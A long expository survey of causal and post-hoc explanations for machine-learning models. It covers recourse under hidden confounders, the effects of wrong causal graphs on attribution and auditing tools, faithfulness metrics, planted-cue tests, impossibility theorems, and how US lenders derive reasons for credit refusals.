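Suppose each person either has a secure job or does not, and either has savings or does not. People then fall into four types: those who would have savings with or without a secure job, those who would have none either way, those who would have savings only with a secure job, and those who would have savings only without one. Nobody can see a person's type, but the data limit how common each type can be.

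If 80% of people with secure jobs have savings, compared with 30% of people without secure jobs, an applicant with neither would either lack savings regardless of his job or have them only with a secure job. With no confounder, the mix of types is the same in both groups. Only 20% of people with secure jobs lack savings, so at most 20% of people in either group would lack them regardless of their job. But 70% of people without secure jobs lack savings, so at least 50 of every 70 people with neither would have savings if they had a secure job. The probability that the applicant would have savings if he had a secure job is therefore between 0.71 and 1.

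Suppose a lender's model outputs 0.3 for someone with only a secure job and 0.7 for someone who also has savings, and the lender approves applicants who score above 0.5. An applicant without a secure job then finds one. If there may be a confounder, people with and without secure jobs can have different mixes, and his chance of having savings could be anything from 0 to 1. His expected output is therefore between 0.3 and 0.7, compared with between 0.59 and 0.7 if there is no confounder. We can guarantee that it is above the approval threshold only if we can rule out the confounder.

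In an example this small, allowing for confounders gives us a result no better than the worst case. The range can narrow when an expert knows that some pairs of variables have no common cause. von Kügelgen and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments some actions passed the threshold despite confounding, but they give no figures. The calculation also grows very quickly as causes are added, since a yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible types.

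Hidden confounders can also let recourse change a model's output without improving the real outcome. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) describes a car insurer whose model charges minivan drivers less. Cautious drivers tend to buy minivans, but owning one does not make a driver more cautious. A customer who buys one to lower their premium will pay less for insurance but be just as likely to crash. If many people do this, minivan ownership will stop predicting safe driving, and the model may drop the discount when it is retrained. König and colleagues would recommend only actions that also improve the real outcome, while still telling auditors that the model uses minivan ownership. But to identify those actions, the insurer needs an accurate causal model of accidents.

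### Learning the graph from the model's behaviour

An analyst who does not trust her own graph can try to learn one from data. Sani and colleagues do this for image classifiers, using only a model's outputs and a list of features that people have labelled in each image. They use an established algorithm called Fast Causal Inference, which allows for hidden confounders. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link whenever a statistical test finds the two variables independent, either overall or among cases that share the values of certain other variables. It then works out what it can about the direction of the remaining links. The analyst adds one fact, that the output cannot affect what is in the image. A feature's link to the output can then be of three kinds:

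- The feature causes the output.
- The feature and the output share a hidden cause, and neither affects the other.
- The feature may cause the output, but the data do not rule out a confounder.

One test of the algorithm used simulated images of bars, circles and triangles. The classifier's output depended only on vertical and horizontal bars, and the researchers deliberately left horizontal bars off the list of features. Triangles were correlated with the output because they appeared more often alongside horizontal bars. The algorithm correctly ruled out triangles as a cause of the output and detected that some unlisted feature affected it.

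Circles and triangles tended to appear together, so if triangles affected the output, circles would be correlated with it too. The circles were not correlated with the output, so the triangles did not affect it. The output could not have caused the triangles either, so the correlation between the triangles and the output had to come from something else. This reasoning assumes that no two effects cancel out exactly, and it works only when the data include a variable like the circles.

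Sani and colleagues also studied a network that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. Across 100 resamples of 240 images, the possible causes of its output that appeared most consistently were collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung and cloudy patches called infiltration. They found this reassuring because doctors associate these findings with pneumonia. The association makes the explanation plausible, but nobody knows the true causes of this network's output, and the network was right on only 75% of its test images.

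Their test on bird photographs shows how coarse variables can give misleading results. To keep the number of combinations manageable, they merged 312 labelled attributes into 26, putting red, yellow and orange into one category. Wing shape and wing pattern came out as stable causes of the network's output, but wing colour did not. The merging may partly explain this, because a network could rely on the difference between red and yellow wings without responding much to a category that contains both.

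Leaving out a feature can also distort an attribution based on a causal model. Sani and colleagues give an example in which a feature that affects the output gets a causally adjusted Shapley value of exactly zero because another feature was omitted.

### Damaging the graph on purpose

Some researchers start with a known causal graph, introduce errors and measure how much worse the explanations get. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind. Its method divides a model's output among the features by moving from a baseline input to the actual one in small steps, and uses a causal graph to pass credit from a feature back to its causes.

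In one experiment, a neural network learned to predict how far a simulated cell had developed from the activity of its genes. A core group of regulator genes drives development in the simulation, so we know which genes the attributions should rank highest. A score of 100 means the attributions rank these regulators above all other genes, and 0 means the ranking is no better than random. With the correct causal graph, the score was 97.8.

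| Damage to arrows among the core genes | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Reversing a quarter of the arrows did more harm than removing half of them. Damaging the arrows among background genes, which play no part in development, had little effect. Michiels and colleagues suggest that false arrows do little harm because the software estimates a strength for each arrow and gives a strength near zero to any arrow the data don't support. If so, a false arrow between two variables with a hidden common cause should do more harm, because the data would seem to support it. Analysts probably draw that kind of false arrow more often than a random one.

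They also tested graphs that omit one of a variable's two causes. The median error in the indirect effects through that variable was between 74% and 79%, compared with 29% when the graph included both causes.

Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) damaged the causal graphs used by *CAFÉ*, a test for auditors that checks whether a model still depends on a feature its owner was supposed to remove. If a lender stops using applicants' addresses but still uses commuting distance, for example, an applicant's address still affects the decision, and a test that changes only the address field will miss this. *CAFÉ* changes the feature, uses a causal graph to update everything downstream of it, and compares the model's outputs before and after.

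Given the correct graphs for two standard test networks, CAFÉ put 93.6% and 95.1% of feature pairs in the right order of remaining influence. When the researchers randomly added, deleted or reversed between 5% and 20% of the arrows, the figure never fell below 89%. With 20% of the arrows changed, however, the error in the estimated size of the influence roughly doubled, and CAFÉ wrongly flagged 27% of clean models on one network and 40% on the other. A single false arrow from the removed feature to an input that the model used raised these rates to 93% and 80%.

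None of the errors introduced into the causal graph caused CAFÉ to miss a model that still depended on the feature. However, the tests used the strictest standard, which flags any influence above zero. An organisation that tolerates a little influence has to measure how much there is, and a wrong graph distorts that measurement most. The tests also did not include errors chosen by someone who wants the model to pass, such as deleting every route from the feature to the output.

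Mazhar and Galhotra recommend including an arrow in the causal model when in doubt, then checking it against the data if it triggers an alarm. Their check rejected every false arrow and only 3% of true ones, but they acknowledge it cannot detect a reversed arrow.

Wrong equations did little harm to CAFÉ's rankings. With straight lines fitted to curved relations, the test still ranked models correctly in 29 of 30 comparisons, but its errors in estimating effect sizes were four to five times those of a more flexible fit. That is accurate enough for an auditor who wants to know which of two models depends more on a feature, but not for Daniel, who needs to know how large a raise to look for.

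### Too few arrows or too many

A deployed model's output can also change because software around it, such as the service that supplies applicants' income data, has failed. Engineers then look for the root cause, which is the component whose own behaviour changed, among many others that only pass the fault on.

Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Independence*, prove that adding arrows or hidden confounders to a causal graph never rules out a set of components whose changed behaviour could explain the difference between normal and faulty data, and may allow new sets. The shortest possible list of root causes therefore stays the same length or gets shorter.

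In the example, W and X are the true root causes, and a third component, Z, is working normally. If the graph has too few links, the changes in W and X cannot fully account for the change in Z's data, so the analysis wrongly lists Z as a root cause and an engineer may repair a healthy component. If the graph has too many links, a change in W alone can sometimes account for all the changes in the data, so the analysis omits X and the engineer may leave a broken component in place. The theorem does not cover graphs with reversed arrows, and it requires that each graph be able to reproduce the data, which a very sparse graph may be unable to do.

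Extra arrows were therefore nearly harmless in the gene experiment and caused false alarms in CAFÉ, but here they can hide a root cause. Including doubtful arrows makes sense for an auditor who wants to catch any remaining influence, but not for an engineer who wants the shortest list of causes.

Rahman and colleagues also tested their method with incorrect graphs, in simulations with strong hidden confounding. With the true graph, the method ranked all the true root causes at the top in 84% to 88% of cases. Adding 50% more links left this at 84%, while deleting half of all links reduced it to 76%. But this measure assumes that the number of root causes is known, so it cannot show whether a list is too long or too short, which is what the theorem is about.

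Large online services are good for testing such methods because engineers can break a component on purpose and check whether the method finds it. These services often consist of dozens or hundreds of small programs, called microservices, that send one another requests. In *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024) compared nine ways of learning a causal graph and 21 ways of finding root causes. No method did well in every situation. All the common ways of learning graphs had trouble with large systems and with the direction of arrows, and wrongly directed arrows were the error that did the most harm in the gene experiment. Results on synthetic data did not reliably predict results on real systems.

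Methods given the true map of which service calls which can still do worse than a simple score that uses no graph. On a test system called Sock Shop, Rahman and colleagues gave two methods this map, and they ranked the right service first in 65% and 54% of cases. The simple score, which measures how far each reading is from its normal range, was right in 75%. On a second system, the methods with the map were right in 52% and 71% of cases, and the simple score in 70%. One possible reason is that a call map leaves out some causal links. Pham and colleagues point out that two services that never call each other can still affect each other if they run on the same machine. Rahman and colleagues' own method did best on both systems, with 88% and 78%, using a generic graph that assumed a hidden common cause behind all the services.

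The simple score also has a weakness, because a fault can grow as it spreads. In *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis*, Pham (2026) considers a service that calls another k times for each request. If each call takes a little longer than usual, the total delay is k times the delay of one call. Normal random variation grows only by a factor of √k, so the calling service looks √k times as abnormal as the one at fault, or three times as abnormal with nine calls.

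Pham's solution combines each service's external readings, such as response time, with internal ones, such as memory use. A faulty service should be abnormal in both, while a service that is only waiting for it should be abnormal only in its external readings. On 735 deliberately caused failures, this method ranked the right service first 68% of the time, averaged over types of fault, a 21% relative improvement over the best of 12 other methods. It needs no graph of the services, but it makes the causal assumption that faults spread between services only through their external behaviour. Pham found that the expected separation between internal readings failed in about a third of the cases.

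## How can an explanation be tested when the true causes are unknown?

Engineers who break a service on purpose know which component an explanation should identify, but nobody has a known answer to check against for a credit model or an X-ray classifier. Testers can instead change the features that an explanation identifies and see how the output responds. They can also build a model with a cause they planted and see whether explanation methods find it.

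### Altering the input

Let s(x) be the model's score for the output in question, such as the predicted risk that led a lender to refuse applicant x. Some explanations give an attribution φ, and others just name a set R of important features. Three scores are common:

- **Infidelity** = E[(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]. The tester subtracts a random change I from the input. The predicted drop in the score is φ · I, which is each feature's attribution times its change, added up. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual drop, so lower is better.
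- **Sufficiency** = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). If the named features are enough to produce the output, the score hardly falls, so lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** = s(x) − s(x with R removed). If the output depends on the named features, removing them lowers the score a lot, so higher is better.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite results even for a very simple model. Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone with a bankruptcy or a recent default, an applicant has both, and an explanation names only the bankruptcy. If we remove only the default, the model still rejects the applicant, so sufficiency is perfect. If we remove only the bankruptcy, the model also still rejects the applicant, so comprehensiveness is as bad as it can be. If the model instead rejected only applicants with both, the same explanation would have perfect comprehensiveness and the worst possible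 sufficiency.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a different explanation does best on each of the three scores. A model has four yes-or-no features and outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing any one feature while keeping the other three lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 for features 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. The output is 1 with only features 1 and 2 present, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. Each explanation below lists the two features to which it gives the highest attributions.

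| Explanation | Attributions | Features named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But it has the worst sufficiency, because the two features it names produce an output of only 1 by themselves. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three explanations as the most faithful by choosing which score to report.

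#### Justifying the choice of score

Shanklin and colleagues argue that more careful measurement would not settle this because the scores test different claims. An explanation that names "savings and income" could mean that those features were enough for the refusal or that the refusal depended on them. Shanklin and colleagues break a score down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight published scores in this form. Comprehensiveness, for instance, uses a single comparison, and a large drop in the model's output counts in the explanation's favour, whereas for sufficiency a large drop counts against it.

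Anyone who picks a score should defend each choice. Shanklin and colleagues accept three kinds of reason: what the explanation is about, what the rules require it to disclose, and what purpose it serves. For example, a developer who wants to remove a false cue needs to know what the output depends on, which is a reason to choose comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues apply this approach to the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants. They find good reasons to compare the applicant with someone near the approval threshold, but no decisive reason for any one way of dividing the joint effect of two features.

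The framework gives an auditor a list of things to justify, but two competent auditors could still reach different scores. I would also discount Shanklin and colleagues' conclusion that the eight scores share a single standard of accuracy and differ only in how they specify its details. The framework covers only scores that judge an explanation by the model's outputs, so much of that agreement is automatic. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject all eight.

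#### Inputs unlike the training data

Like the marginal rule, all of these scores can require running the model on inputs unlike its training data. One published test for image classifiers replaces blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, a pattern no real X-ray contains. If the output changes, the blocks may have covered evidence the network was using, or the network may just be responding erratically to an unfamiliar kind of image.

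The problem also affects the models f = x1 and f = x2, which agree on every real person because the two features are always equal. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, then for a person with both features at 1, an explanation that names x1 has perfect sufficiency for f = x1 and the worst possible sufficiency for f = x2.

Testers can make smaller changes, which keep the input realistic but show only how the model behaves on similar inputs. They can also delete the features from the training data and retrain the model, so that it has been trained on inputs with those features missing. Shanklin and colleagues exclude retraining from their framework because it changes the model itself, and the retrained model may work differently from the one the lender uses.

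### Planting the answer

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on false cues. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and the cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In one case, they pasted the tag onto all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate a child's age group from the X-ray.

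They also checked that each network had learned to rely on the cue. They added the cue to images that the network had put in another class, and counted the network as contaminated only if more than 85% of those images moved to the class associated with the cue. Networks served as clean controls if each cue moved fewer than 10% of the images.

The study covered three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, which give each pixel an attribution; concept scores, which measure how much an output depends on a concept the user specifies, such as "hospital tag"; and rankings of the training images by their influence on an output. When the tester knew the cue and looked at images that contained it, heatmaps and concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes but did less well with the blur. A tester who doesn't know about the cue may have only ordinary images, and on those no method could conclusively distinguish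 a contaminated network from a clean one. Some heatmaps also falsely suggested that a clean network relied on a cue.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They warned only one of two groups about possible false cues. No explanation helped the unwarned group spot a contaminated classifier. In the warned group, only concept scores helped, and only when the cue was visible.

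This result is worrying for auditing because auditors most need explanations to find cues they don't already suspect. An auditor who suspects the hospital tag can test it by adding it to some images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offered a more hopeful view, suggesting in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. It proposed a way to compare all types of explanation method on that task.

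#### Texts written from a known causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses texts generated from known causes. It defines a causal model for each of three tasks: predicting from an interview whether a nurse will face violence at work, diagnosing a disease from a forum post, and rating a job applicant from a personal statement. Each causal model has at least eight variables, called concepts, such as age, education or dizziness. In the job task, gender affects the applicant's true rating only through other concepts, including education and work experience. The causal model's equations generate a set of concept values, and the language model GPT-4o turns them into a text of 300 to 350 words, following a randomly chosen template and an invented persona.

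The researchers create a counterfactual text using the same three steps as in the calculation for Maria's income. They keep the template, the persona and all the random numbers from the original. They change one concept and recompute every concept downstream of it. GPT-4o then writes the new text, with no randomness in its choice of words. The difference between the tested model's outputs on the two texts is the exact effect of the change, and a good explanation method should estimate this effect without seeing the second text.

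Toker and colleagues tried eight methods on five language models, three of which they had trained on the task. The table shows some of the results. "Error" combines three measures of distance from the true effect. "Correct order" is how often a method correctly ranked the effects of two changes. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct order (1 is perfect) |
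|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, using a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Find a similar text, using general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Have a language model write the counterfactual | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the model's internals (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The first three methods search a collection for a text that resembles the original but has the changed concept, then compare the model's outputs for the two. When GPT-4o rated job applicants, the three concepts with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. Even the best of these methods listed education, work experience and age, so an auditor relying on it would have missed race.

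The method also did much better on some models than on others. It got the order right 88% of the time for DeBERTa, a small network trained on the task and similar to the one the method uses, but only 70% of the time for GPT-4o. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

#### From planted causes to real ones

The ranking of explanation methods depends partly on how a benchmark's correct answers were built. On CEBaB, an older benchmark, language models that wrote counterfactuals beat the search methods, the opposite of the result on *LIBERTy*. CEBaB used short restaurant reviews with four concepts, and people wrote the counterfactuals by editing the reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, whereas in *LIBERTy* a change to one concept also changes others downstream. The search methods may also benefit on *LIBERTy* because the texts they find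 come from the same causal model as the test.

Failure to detect a planted cause is strong evidence against a method, because researchers usually make such causes strong and know exactly what to look for. Success is weaker evidence for a method, because a real model may combine dozens of weak cues, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' planted cues controlled the output of contaminated networks almost completely. The same paper cites a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, a cue that is probably more like the blur than the tag. Toker and colleagues say they did not intend their causal models to mirror the real world.

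The most useful planted test for an auditor therefore imitates the suspected fault in a copy of the model and data under audit. If an explanation method can't find a weak, blurry cue planted there, its failure to find such a fault in the real model is very weak evidence that the fault is absent. If it does find the cue, the auditor has some evidence that the method can detect faults of that kind, but not other kinds.

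### What a correct explanation lets a reader infer

A reader may draw the wrong conclusion from an attribution even when the software has calculated it perfectly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for any method with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. Second, if a model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature must get the attribution it would get by itself. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along the path from a baseline input to the actual one.

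The theorem covers questions about how small changes to a case affect the model's output, such as whether slightly more income would raise or lower an applicant's score. It assumes that income can vary continuously within a range around her value and that some baseline cases lie outside that range. It also assumes that the model could be any member of a class that includes piecewise linear functions with a few pieces, such as the class of neural networks of reasonable size.

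Imagine a reader who sees only the attribution and must answer "raises" or "lowers". Let specificity be her chance of being right for the least favourable model in which income raises the score, and sensitivity her chance for the least favourable model in which it lowers the score. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each and already reaches that limit.

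If a model uses only income, its output for an applicant is 0.6 and its average output is 0.5, the attribution for income must be 0.1, whether the output rises or falls with income near hers. Two models can also have identical outputs for everyone with an income like hers and still produce different attributions for her. If their average outputs are 0.5 and 0.7, the attributions are 0.1 and −0.1.

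This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested models trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 test cases per network. To get the true answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment, both at identifying the direction of a feature's effect and at detecting whether the output was especially sensitive to it. Methods based on the model's slope near the test case did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

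These attributions correctly compare a case with the average case but, like Maria's, they don't show the effect of a particular change. For a linear credit model, that comparison and the effect of a change are closely related, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Anyone who can query the model can test small changes directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Five random queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, according to Bilodeau and colleagues' formula. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so checking ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000.

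#### Narrowing down the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation tells the reader anything new about the model. For example, the explanation "The model refused you because its output was 'refuse'" is perfectly faithful but useless.

They start with the class of models that the reader considers possible. The output for one case rules out some of them, and the explanation should rule out more. To measure how much freedom is left, they use Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class F can fit random labels. Draw n cases x₁ to xₙ, toss a coin for each to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the model in F that follows the tosses most closely:

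Rₙ(F) = E[ largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) over all f in F ]

An explanation is informative if Rₙ is smaller for models that match both the output and the explanation than for models that match only the output.

If the reader knows that a model is linear, its slopes and output at one point determine the whole model. If the model could also have tiny, steep ripples, the slopes at that point may belong to a ripple, and they no longer constrain the outputs anywhere else. Other explanations also stop constraining the outputs elsewhere once the class of possible models is large enough.

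| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the case | Any smooth function | The slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| A nearby case with the opposite decision | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | The tree has a limited depth |
| The nearest case with the opposite decision | | Always, for these classes |

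SHAP has its place in the table because, although it averages the model's output over a wide range of inputs, one applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average and on inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough tree can therefore assign any outputs to any finite set of other people, in tiny regions that avoid those inputs, without changing her SHAP values. The last row relies on the nearest case with the opposite decision, which guarantees that every closer case gets the same decision as the applicant. Ordinary software doesn't provide this guarantee because it searches for a nearby case, which may not be the nearest.

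I think the mathematics of Günther and colleagues is right, but they go a little too far in concluding that nobody can deduce anything tangible from these explanations without further assurances. If a lender correctly tells an applicant that the model would approve her with 14,000 in her account and everything else unchanged, she learns a fact about the one alternative she cares about. Their analysis treats that fact as uninformative because a single point is negligible in a large space of possible inputs. Their measure also sets no threshold for what counts as simple enough, as they acknowledge, and some accurate image classifiers have quite gentle curves.

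Attributions can fail even for very simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for such functions when they have one group of correlated features. To illustrate the problem with giving each feature one number, take a model that outputs 1 only if two features are both present. Removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. If each feature gets an attribution of 1 to match the effect of removing it alone, the attributions add up to 2, but removing both lowers the output by only 1. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes giving attributions to groups of features instead.

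### Saying where an explanation holds

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and is refused a loan. The bank advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so she expects to qualify at 34. But her age and income will have changed by then, so she will never match exactly the case the bank described.

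By then her age and income will have changed as well as her balance. She is assuming that the advice will still hold after those changes, and that a balance of more than $14,000 would be just as good. With a random forest, either assumption can be false. The original advice was a correct counterfactual, but she couldn't have known from it that these assumptions might be wrong.

Their proposal is that whoever provides an explanation should attach a card stating the region in which it holds. The sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit records, for an applicant with no savings. The lender advises him to open a savings account and build it up to 100 marks, and adds the following:

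- The advice stays valid for any higher amount of savings, as long as he does not open a checking account.
- His housing and any other loans make no difference.
- A change in his job or in the number of people who depend on him could alter the decision.
- Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

Details like the warning about the checking account justify the card. Someone who goes to a bank to open a savings account could easily open a checking account on the same visit, with no reason to think it mattered. Günther and colleagues also prove that adding such a region makes a counterfactual informative in the sense of their earlier paper, even when the model could be very complicated. If the region is tiny, the applicant can see that the advice is fragile.

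They design a second card for doctors who use SHAP with a model of heart disease. A common plot shows the SHAP value for age across many patients, and doctors may take a rising line to mean that the predicted risk rises with age. In one of their examples, the line rises even though the model's output for the patient falls as age increases, because changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features. The card covers the patient's 50 nearest neighbours and adds a band showing the smallest and largest changes in output when the software varies each person's age and holds everything else fixed. If the band is wide, the doctor should not read the line as an effect of age.

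Nobody has yet tested whether people understand these cards, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. The loan example uses a decision tree, where the region is fairly easy to find. Finding it would be harder for a large neural network, and the applicant would have to trust the lender's calculation. The region describes only the model's inputs, so Daniel would still have needed an accurate causal model to know how much a raise would increase his savings. A card also describes the model the lender uses today, and a different model may score the applicant in two years.

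## Do the reasons lenders give for refusing credit match their models?

When a US lender refuses someone credit, it must either state its principal reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. Lenders must also send this statement, called an adverse action notice, after some other unwelcome decisions, such as cutting a credit limit. The nonprofit research centre FinRegLab reported in its overview *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) that machine-learning models were deciding applications from hundreds of thousands of US consumers and small businesses every week. Each refusal needs an explanation that fits in a letter and is accurate enough to satisfy the law.

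### What the law requires

Lenders' duty to give reasons for refusing credit comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress amended in 1976 to require them, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Regulation B sets out the details for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Blattner and Spiess (2023) explain in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that the rules discourage lenders from giving more than four reasons, let them choose the method, and don't require the notice to say whether a value was too high or too low. The notices are meant to deter discrimination, help people find errors in their credit reports, and help them learn to manage their finances.

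The phrase "principal reasons" refers to the lender's decision process, including its model, rather than to events in the applicant's life. The official commentary on Regulation B, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, requires reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Maria's lost job put her at risk, but it never entered her second lender's model, so an accurate notice would instead name her cash advance, which the model scored.

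This requirement favours the marginal rule for attributions, because the conditional and causal rules can both attribute part of a result to a factor the lender never scored. Some reasons don't come from a model. If a lender automatically turns down everyone with a bankruptcy on file, that policy is the reason for the refusal, whatever the model's score.

The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), issued a circular in 2022 confirming that the duty applies in full when a complex algorithm makes the decision. The circular reminded lenders to validate any explanation method that only approximates their model, though it didn't specify how. The CFPB withdrew it in May 2025, along with other guidance. In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B itself. The final rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), has an effective date in July 2026 and covers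 three subjects:

- Lenders are no longer liable under this Act for a neutral policy just because it has a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
- The ban on discouraging people from applying is narrower.
- Special credit programmes for particular groups face new conditions.

Neither step changed the duty to give reasons. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the statute, the notification requirements and the commentary on accuracy still stand. Only the regulator's explicit reminder to lenders to check their explanation methods is gone. Treating applicants differently because of their race or sex also remains illegal. Notices mainly deter this kind of discrimination, which a lender could hide by giving an innocuous but inaccurate reason.

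### From a score to a letter

The details differ between lenders, but a typical process has five steps:

1. Choose a reference, such as an approved applicant or the average of a group.
2. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the features.
3. Combine related features, such as several measures of missed payments.
4. Keep the largest contributions that count against the applicant, usually up to four.
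5. Match each one to a reason code, which is a standard phrase such as "Length of employment".

The last steps in producing the stated reasons discard information, and they discard more when the model is large. Blattner and Spiess point out that lenders may have to summarise the behaviour of hundreds or thousands of features in four phrases. Many lenders use the sample phrases in Regulation B because these reduce legal uncertainty and reveal little about how the lender decides.

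Researchers at Wells Fargo published a specific version of this process in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Their method, baseline Shapley (B-Shap), calculates Shapley values by comparing the applicant with a single approved profile. The factors with the largest values become the reasons given for refusal. For models with more than about 20 predictors, the researchers recommend first merging correlated predictors into fewer, distinct factors.

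B-Shap uses only the model and two profiles, so it can't attribute a refusal to a factor the model doesn't use. But Shanklin and colleagues show that it can still leave out the factor an applicant most needs to know about. Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use add 4 to the log odds of default (the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which many credit models add up their inputs) when they occur together, but nothing separately. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

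| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Fall in log odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy card use | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's card use wrongly, correcting the entry would help more than anything on the notice, but the applicant would have no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would include card use in this example, but could still omit it if the model used dozens of factors.

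Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If a model penalises anyone who has a bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant has both, correcting only one wouldn't remove the penalty. The ranking would therefore give no weight to either.

### Choosing the reference applicant

The official commentary on Regulation B gives two examples of acceptable references: the average of all applicants, and the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Maria's first lender adds a fifth of income to savings and requires a score of 13,500. With an income of 30,000 and savings of 5,000, she scored 11,000. Suppose applicants who barely pass have lower incomes but more savings than the average applicant.

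| Reference | Income | Savings | Score | Shortfall due to income | Shortfall due to savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 40,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 | **2,000** | 1,000 |
| Average of those who just pass | 33,000 | 7,000 | 13,600 | 600 | **2,000** |

Her leading reason is income with one reference and savings with the other, and both describe the same model accurately. With only two features, the notice would probably list both, but when a model has hundreds, the reference can determine which four are listed.

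The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, so Shanklin and colleagues prefer to compare the applicant with a reference near the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. Such a profile would probably pass easily and may not resemble any real applicant.

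Even comparison groups drawn from near the approval threshold can produce different explanations for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested this with simulated credit records, for which they knew the true risk of default. They trained a gradient-boosted model, which is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The researchers refused the riskiest 20% of applicants and explained 400 refusals in each of five simulated populations. They sorted the features into six groups, including missed payments and revolving credit, which is mostly card borrowing. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant, measured by how often the model's trees put the two together.

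Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. With the references fixed, replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed the leading reason for about 7%. Using different boosting software changed it for between 3% and 6%.

One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available card limit. The table shows some of the contributions to the gap in log odds. Positive numbers count against the applicant.

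| Factor | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | **+1.87** | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | **+1.14** |
| Age of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |

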